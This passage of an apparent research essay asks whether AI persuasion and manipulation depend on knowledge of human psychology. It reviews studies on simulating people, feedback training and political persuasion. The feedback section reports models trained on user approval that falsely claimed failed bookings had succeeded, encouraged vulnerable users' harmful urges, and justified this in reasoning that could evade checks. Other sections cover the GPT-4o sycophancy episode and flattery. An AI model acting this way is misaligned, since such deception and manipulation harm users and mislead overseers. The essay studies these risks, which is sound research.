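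Another objection, that Centaur may have overfitted, does matter for misuse. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, researchers at Zhejiang University argue that Centaur probably did overfit, meaning that it learned quirks of its training data that won't hold elsewhere. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar suspicion. The results on unfamiliar experiments are evidence against the simplest version of this criticism, but they don't rule it out. For example, the game with three slot machines closely resembles the two-machine games in Psych-101.

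*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit from a different kind of data. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. In studies it had never seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than the base model's (36% in the abstract of the conference version). Pretraining therefore leaves a lot about people unlearned, and a fairly small amount of the right data can teach a model some of it.

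### Simulating particular people

Predicting what one person will say is harder than predicting an average. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society, for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. A model then had to imitate each participant. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, and the new version uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models.

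Their design can separate the effects of pretraining, later training and the prompt. The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the person on the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll on subjects such as religion, family and politics. Park and colleagues removed questions that the interview or other survey items had already covered.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
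| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, told only demographics | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5, given both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees, given demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight), given both | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned, given only demographics | 62.2% |
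| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned, given both | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

When Opus 5.5 was given only a person's age, race, politics and similar details, it predicted their answers barely better than always choosing the most common answer. Its general knowledge of which groups hold which opinions was almost useless for predicting individuals. Most of the improvement came from what people said about themselves. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on other participants' answers added about six points, but only when the model also had the interviews and surveys.

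The decision trees, a simple statistical method that learns nothing from text, matched Opus 5.5, but they needed hundreds of other people's answers to the question they were predicting. Opus 5.5 needed none, so pretraining substituted for that data. Pretraining also let the model draw conclusions from the interviews. For instance, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten.

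The widely repeated figure of 85% comes from an earlier version of this study. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* explains that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, which doesn't mean that the simulations got 85% of answers right. On the same relative measure, the best result for Opus 5.5 is about 92%, but always giving the most common answer scores about 75%.

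The interviews didn't improve every prediction. In the money games, simulations with the interview and survey answers were no more accurate than those with demographics alone, and neither reliably beat guessing the average choice. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* also found that more detail hardly helped on social media. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports the study's results. The study asked 27 models to predict how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 posts, and the models were right 70.7% of the time. Always choosing the most common reaction would have scored 79.3%. On a simpler test of likes against dislikes, using a measure that gives no credit for guessing the majority, the best models scored about 65.5%, where chance is 50%.

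The most useful information about an individual came from the prompt, which a restriction on training data would not cover. Inferring facts about a named person is a separate problem that belongs with fraud and profiling.

### Reasoning about other minds

Predicting what people will do sometimes requires working out what they believe, even when those beliefs are false. Psychologists test this ability with false-belief tasks. In one example, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and someone then moves the book to a basket. A child who understands that John doesn't know the book was moved will say that he'll look in the box.

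*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute over whether models can do this. In a 2024 study, Kosinski had an assistant write forty new tasks so that the model couldn't have seen them in training, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old. A year earlier, Ullman had shown that such results could be fragile. When he changed the stories slightly so that the character was no longer mistaken, GPT-3.5 often answered as if she still were.

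Later models do much better, at least on fairly simple tasks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 beat human participants by about 25 percentage points on false-belief tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, and Claude Opus 4.1 did 18 points worse. Newer models have since been released.

Outsiders can't inspect how large commercial models are trained, which makes it hard to tell where the ability comes from. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages like the one about John. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Instruction tuning, the post-training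 that teaches a model to follow requests, made no significant difference, and one of the best performers was a base model without it.

This is the clearest evidence that some of the ability comes from pretraining alone. It doesn't explain the jump to GPT-5, which may come in large part from later training in step-by-step reasoning. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) leaves open how much pretraining and later tuning each contribute, because earlier comparisons mostly involved models that also differed in size or design.

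### Textbooks or everything else

Skladany's ban would work best if models got their knowledge of people from behavioural science. Researchers could test this by training one model without psychology texts and another without an equal amount of random text, then comparing how well they predict people. They could repeat the test with novels, forums or letters. No published study appears to have run such an experiment, or to have traced a model's predictions about people to particular kinds of pretraining text. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* lists testing which pretraining text improves reasoning about minds as future work.

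Indirect evidence suggests that much of what models learn about human behaviour is spread widely across text. Trott and colleagues noticed that models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when a passage ended "John thinks the book is in the…" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the…". They then found the same tendency in the human data, about as strong as in the models. People often write "thinks" when they suspect someone is wrong, and a model could pick this up from almost any novel or argument online.

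TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports that researchers wrote personality questions based on various books and had GPT-4 predict people's average answers. Its predictions scored 0.71 (where 1 is perfect) for questions based on a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for those based on an astrology book. This is some evidence against the view that knowledge of human behaviour sits mainly in the scientific literature, although the astrology questions may simply have been easier.

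Some kinds of ordinary text may teach models more about human behaviour than others do. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) argues that news articles, books and Wikipedia are poor material for learning about other minds, because their writers address a general audience. In conversation, people have to keep track of what a particular listener knows. If this is right, forums and letters may matter more than their share of the text suggests. The paper offered this argument to explain why models at the time did badly at reasoning about other minds. Later models do much better, but nobody has tested the claim about sources.

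Research data and papers surely contribute something to what models learn about human behaviour. Centaur's gains came from records of psychology experiments, which ordinary prose rarely contains. A model that forecasts the results of economics trials could also learn from reports of earlier trials, at least that most effects are small. Excluding behavioural science from training data might therefore well make a model worse at predicting the size of effects in controlled studies. It seems much less likely to remove the knowledge that a frightened tenant writes differently from an angry one.

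### How models get people wrong

Models tend to simulate people as more alike than they are. When Opus 5.5 was given only demographics, its simulated answers in Park and colleagues' study varied 70% as much as the real ones. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) reported a related problem in GPT-3.5. Opus 5.5's simulated people also held views that fit their politics too closely. The correlation between their attitudes and their left-right position averaged 0.57, compared with 0.26 for the real participants. Adding interviews and survey answers closed about 60% of that gap.

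It did not correct another error, which was that the simulated people were too rational. In the money games, their choices were closer than the participants' to those that earn the most. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model made the opposite error and gave away more than people do. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a related difference between GPT-5 and people. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that someone who doesn't know will look there. GPT-5 did not show this bias. This makes it better than people at the task, but if it predicts that people will reason as it does, it will miss a mistake they commonly make.

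Models can also produce an effect that real people don't show. One of the five experiments in Park and colleagues' study had almost no effect on the participants (0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance), but simulations based on demographics showed a clear effect of 0.23. We would expect this if the model were repeating the usual finding, though a single case can't prove it. Models have even more trouble with interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

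Models predict some people's behaviour more accurately than others'. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 picked the right outcome of published field experiments about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender or those conducted outside the West. Bickley notes that in the survey experiments GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Training on behavioural data won't necessarily fix this. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards educated people in rich Western democracies, and Park and colleagues interviewed only Americans, in English.

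## What models learn about people from users' feedback and conversations

Developers also train models on ratings and conversation logs, a second kind of human-generated data that a ban on psychology books and papers would not cover. A model trained on this data could learn that flattery works even if it had never been trained on text about flattery.

### How a rating becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly use people's choices between answers to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which learns to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

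P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people pick answer A over answer B 60% of the time, training moves the difference between the reward model's scores for them, r_A − r_B, towards ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Finally, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those that scored highly. The reward model is used in place of human raters because people could never rate so many answers.

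The last step can turn people's mild preference into something the chatbot does almost every time. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. In the simplest case, the optimal chatbot multiplies its original odds of giving answer A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose people prefer a flattering answer A to a candid answer B 60% of the time, or by odds of 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot originally gives each half the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot flatters 98% of the time. Actual training combines several rewards and seldom reaches this optimum, but a small bias in the ratings can still have a large effect.

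A reward model is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, but a narrow one because it predicts only approval. Developers can also reward something other than approval. For example, researchers trained a reward model for political persuasion.

People can approve of a response that isn't in their interest. Someone who asks whether to quit his job rates the advice within a minute, months before he finds out whether it was good. People also like to hear that they are right. And they often can't see what the system did, so they give a false report of success the same thumbs-up as a true one.

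### Training a model to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Another model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, and language models played the users, rating each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both.

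They used four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or table, which the booking tool fails to process | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
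| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

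In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The rest were described as independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

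Such a small group is enough if the model can tell who is in it. Suppose the model gains a point for encouraging a vulnerable user and loses a point for encouraging anyone else. If it can't tell them apart, encouraging everyone raises its score only when more than half of users are vulnerable. If it can, encouraging only the vulnerable users raises its score however rare they are.

Because the word "gullible" in a profile is a strong hint that a user is vulnerable, Williams and colleagues also tried weaker hints. Half of the users in these tests were vulnerable. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than when profiles mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the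 opening messages were identical, so the model could tell the groups apart only by how users responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest.

The colour result matters most for the case for restriction. The idea that people who like red are easy to exploit isn't in any textbook, so the model must have learned it from feedback. But the model had already learned from pretraining how to sound encouraging and how to excuse a theft, and the training method could only reinforce replies that it already produced by chance. The experiment shows that feedback can teach a model which behaviour works on whom, but not that feedback could teach a model about people from nothing.

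### The attempted fixes

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. The tests also missed the harmful behaviour when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The trained model scored the same as the original because a test that doesn't resemble a vulnerable user never triggers the behaviour.

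The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. The filter missed many of these replies, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors. In filtering feedback, as in filtering books about psychology, the subtle cases are the hardest to recognise.

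When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so someone checking that reasoning for bad intent might miss the problem.

These results are limited evidence about the real world because the users were simulated. A language model told to act as a dependent patient may approve of things that few actual patients would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for a harmful choice to reliably please the user. Most of the exact rates are therefore weak evidence about deployed chatbots. The researchers also trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable. They respond that targeting needs only a small minority of users to reward bad answers, which seems likely enough. They also cite a study by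 Jiaxin Wen and others in which feedback training made models better at misleading human evaluators about whether answers and code were correct.

A model trained on feedback from hired raters is less able to target individuals, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answers. It can learn what pleases raters on average, whereas a chatbot that remembers past conversations has much more information about each user.

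### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it was using in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please people "sycophancy".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

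The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI never published an experiment that separated their effects, so the case doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. The model's standing instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have obtained the versions from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain some of the flattery.

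OpenAI's checks failed because they relied on the same kind of approval. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' concerns. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

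GPT-4o presumably had the knowledge it needed to flatter users before the update. The update made it more likely to do so, and OpenAI removed the behaviour by restoring an earlier version, without having to remove any knowledge. But the ratings contained information about what users like, and training passed that information on to the model.

### Flattery and dependence in later studies

Evidence from people suggests that flattery wins their approval while making their judgement worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers then gave the models Reddit forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writers 51% of the time.

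In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who used a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who used a critical one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher and said they were more likely to return. A developer who looked only at ratings and repeat visits would therefore choose the flattering version, even though it was the worse adviser.

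The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The experiment also doesn't show where flattery comes from. Models could learn some of it from pretraining rather than feedback, and Williams and colleagues note that nobody has clearly separated the two sources.

Deployed chatbots show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether they might leave someone with false beliefs or replace their moral judgement or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people consulted Claude compulsively, on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first, and some treated it as a romantic partner.

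In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. Approval was higher than usual when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but much lower when they had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. Ratings seem to reflect harm only when users notice it during the conversation.

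Raw ratings needn't determine how a model behaves, though. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, then picked the answers the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So careful training had removed most of the bias towards disempowering answers that raw approval would have introduced, but it hadn't made the preference model favour less disempowering ones.

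Among the conversations that users rated, the share that was risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed or because more vulnerable people had started using Claude and rating it. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the classifier made mistakes, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

Newer models also flatter when someone pushes them to. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models hidden objectives in 1,000 scenarios and had another model score the conversations for 15 manipulative tactics. Flattering feedback was among the three most common, averaging more than 3 points out of 10, while encouraging dependence averaged between 2 and 3. This is weak evidence about ordinary use because the objectives were hidden and the users were simulated. Four of the five models with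 the highest general ability also had the highest manipulation scores, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower. Yue and colleagues suggest that its later training may be the reason. If they're right, a model can know a lot about people without being inclined to use that knowledge against them.

### What developers do with conversations

OpenAI trains on conversations from consumer services such as ChatGPT unless the user opts out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). Opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, or on business customers' data unless those customers choose to share it.

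Anthropic's summary of its training data lists chats from users who sent feedback or otherwise agreed. Intelligibberish's *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026), a blog's comparison of four assistants, reports that Anthropic has trained Claude on users' chats by default since September 2025, and that it keeps chats for 30 days, or five years for people who leave training on. The audit reports that Google also trains Gemini on chats by default, with an adjustable retention period of 18 months. Sharma and colleagues confirm that Anthropic keeps conversations with feedback longer than ordinary ones.

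Advertising gives a company another reason to learn about its users. OpenAI began showing ads to ChatGPT users in the United States in February 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, the American privacy policy that took effect on September 10 lets OpenAI use personal data, including what people type and upload, to train models and to target ads at users of the Free and Go plans. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that these users can control which data OpenAI uses to personalize ads, and that the company keeps ad data for up to 30 days. Askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI says it doesn't give conversations to advertisers. The company could still choose ads based on what users tell the chatbot without sharing those conversations.

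Opt-outs protect the people who use them but do little to limit what a model learns about people in general. If half of all users opted out, the developer could still learn from the other half that people like praise. Opting out of training also doesn't stop a chatbot from using what someone tells it during the conversation.

### Restricting feedback as well as text

The first premise of the case for restriction is that models get their knowledge of people from human-generated data, and this still holds broadly. Ratings and logs come from people. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were language models that had learned about people from human text, so the knowledge still came indirectly from people. But Skladany's ban covers only research on behaviour, so under the ban a model could still learn from ratings alone which appeals work on whom.

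Feedback casts more doubt on the fourth premise, that a model can't easily regain what a filter removed. Most runs in the experiment sampled only 160 conversations per environment in each round, trained on the ten best and ten worst, and needed no human raters. Anyone who can retrain an open-weight model could try the same with a filtered one, using an unfiltered model to simulate the users. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would fail if the filtered model never produced a manipulative reply that training could reward, but a model trained on novels and forum arguments probably would produce some. A company that runs its model on its own servers can prevent outsiders from retraining it, but it still has to decide what to do with its own users' ratings.

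Developers would lose a lot by giving up feedback altogether. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and developers also use human preferences to make models more honest and less willing to help with harm. Shah similarly objected that a ban on human models would rule out supervising how a system reasons. Logs also have protective uses. Sharma and colleagues could trace a year of risky conversations only because Anthropic had kept the conversations that users rated.

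A narrower restriction might keep most of the benefit. A developer could train on ratings from hired people whom the model knows nothing about, or remove users' profiles and saved memories before training on their ratings. This would have hidden the favourite colours in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It would have helped less in the version where conversations opened identically, because the model distinguished users by their replies. A developer could also ask people weeks later whether the advice had helped, though this costs more than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and gets fewer answers.

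## Whether knowledge of psychology is what makes AI persuasive

The second premise of the case for restriction is that AI systems' knowledge of human psychology contributes materially to harm. A chatbot might have this knowledge and still persuade people mainly by other means. The best evidence comes from experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's opinions, mostly about politics. If persuasion depended on exploiting human weaknesses, chatbots should do best when researchers tell them to use psychological techniques or give them details about the person. In the largest set of experiments, however, they did best when researchers told them to supply facts.

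### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 percentage points, meaning that a conversation moved people 9.4 points along the scale.

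The table shows how much each change to the model or its instructions added.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025, not August 2024) | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks the replies of open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning open-weight models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
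| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o's post-training increased its persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points that the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Neither result shows what kind of knowledge helped. Larger models contain more information about people, but also about subjects such as housing policy, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed in GPT-4o.

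The persuasion reward model works like the reward models that developers train on users' ratings, but it predicts opinion change instead of approval. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations whose effects they had measured. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. In the study's preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) report that selecting replies this way raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations didn't reliably make them more persuasive.

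The prompts give the most direct evidence on psychology. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, several of which came from research on persuasion. The basic prompt was just "Be as persuasive as you can." Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the effect by 2.26 points over the basic prompt, from 8.34 to 10.60, and the next-best strategy raised it by 1.37 points. Two well-known psychological techniques did significantly worse than the basic prompt. One was moral reframing, in which the persuader argues from the listener's own moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

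This comparison counts against the idea that such techniques are what makes a chatbot persuasive, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade without knowledge of people. Every model had learned about people in pretraining, and under the basic prompt it could use anything it had learned. The comparison shows only that a model persuades less well when told to concentrate on these techniques. It may also have carried them out badly. Deep canvassing, for example, depends on the listener feeling heard, which may be harder in a typed chat than on a doorstep.

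### The figure of 0.30 points per claim

To find out why the fact-heavy prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable claims, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by an average of 0.30 percentage points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the prompt asked for facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. At that rate, 15 extra claims would correspond to a gain of 4.5 points.

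This figure is a correlation because the researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims. They compared each prompt's average number of claims with its average effect and measured the slope of the relationship. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people who were easier to persuade happened to get the prompts that produced more claims. But a prompt that asks for evidence may also make the model write more or sound more certain, and we can't tell from the slope which of these changes persuaded people. The relationship is also estimated from only a few prompts in each experiment. The average correlation was 0.77, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.09 to 0.99.

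Other comparisons in the study also link persuasion to the number of claims. The reward model increased both the number of claims and persuasion most in the open-weight models. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

### The fall in accuracy

Many of the extra claims were false. A fact-checking model with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but claims made in the most persuasive settings were less accurate. With the fact-heavy prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model also made the open-weight models slightly less accurate. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalization would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed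 at the start. In those conditions, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, which made its claims somewhat less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting the facts as manipulation, so some of these conversations were manipulative by their definition. But a model can get a statistic wrong without knowing any psychology, so filtering psychology out of its training data would not prevent such errors.

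### An experiment where asking for facts did not help

The fact-heavy prompt doesn't make every newer model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same prompt to seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about the American minimum wage and about college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, conversations raised the share of people who supported lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of up to a minute in which a person made the case. Overall, the fact-heavy prompt did no better than a plain request to persuade. In the second experiment, it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. It appeared to increase the effects of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 by about three points each.

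Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Explicit sources, evidence and numbers had no detectable association with changes of opinion. Suggesting that the person take some action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association. Asking about the person's situation and affirming their feelings were also associated with larger changes, while rebutting what they said was associated with smaller ones. These results seem to give more support to the idea that knowledge of psychology makes AI persuasive, but the strategies were not assigned at random, so a chatbot may have suggested signing a petition because the person already seemed to agree.

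The two studies may also differ less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was on a scale from 1 to 5 and didn't count individual claims. Their chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, so even the plain prompt may have produced plenty of facts. In that case, asking for more facts would mostly have displaced other content that helps persuade. Lin and others found that chatbots persuaded less when forbidden to use facts, but Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model worse in general. The results from Chen and colleagues are still a good reason not to assume that 0.30 points per claim holds for every model.

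### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss one of ten British policy questions by text with either an AI system or an expert human persuader, without telling them which. The AI systems, which included Claude, GPT and Gemini models, used the fact-heavy strategy. The experts could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

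| Persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves and spent about eight hours on paid research. The 43 who came back for coaching practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more claims, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points before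 coaching and 4.1 after.

An unrestricted AI system wrote 294 words per message and started replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI limited to about the debaters' message length and speed. This version made 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, and the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

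At human length and speed, then, what these models had learned about people from their training data gave them no measurable edge over expert debaters. When the AI was slowed down, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. This fits the view that the AI persuaded mainly by supplying information.

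The number of claims doesn't explain everything, however. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims, a 54% increase, which implies an average of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or people may have responded to something else. The slowed AI also moved opinion about twice as far as the random online workers did, even without its advantage in speed. Much of that difference could come from knowing more about the policies, but the experiment doesn't separate this from a better understanding of the listener.

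Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging any of them. Behavioural scientists study mental shortcuts like this last one, but a chatbot could exploit this human weakness without having any knowledge of it.

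Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Persuading people to give money

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, since changing an opinion costs them nothing. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect.

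The prompt told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because an earlier study had found this kind of information effective at getting people to take political action. The same study found that conversations dense with information were less effective at this, even though they change opinions well. The methods that change people's opinions may therefore differ from those that get them to act, and a fraudster needs his victim to act by sending money.

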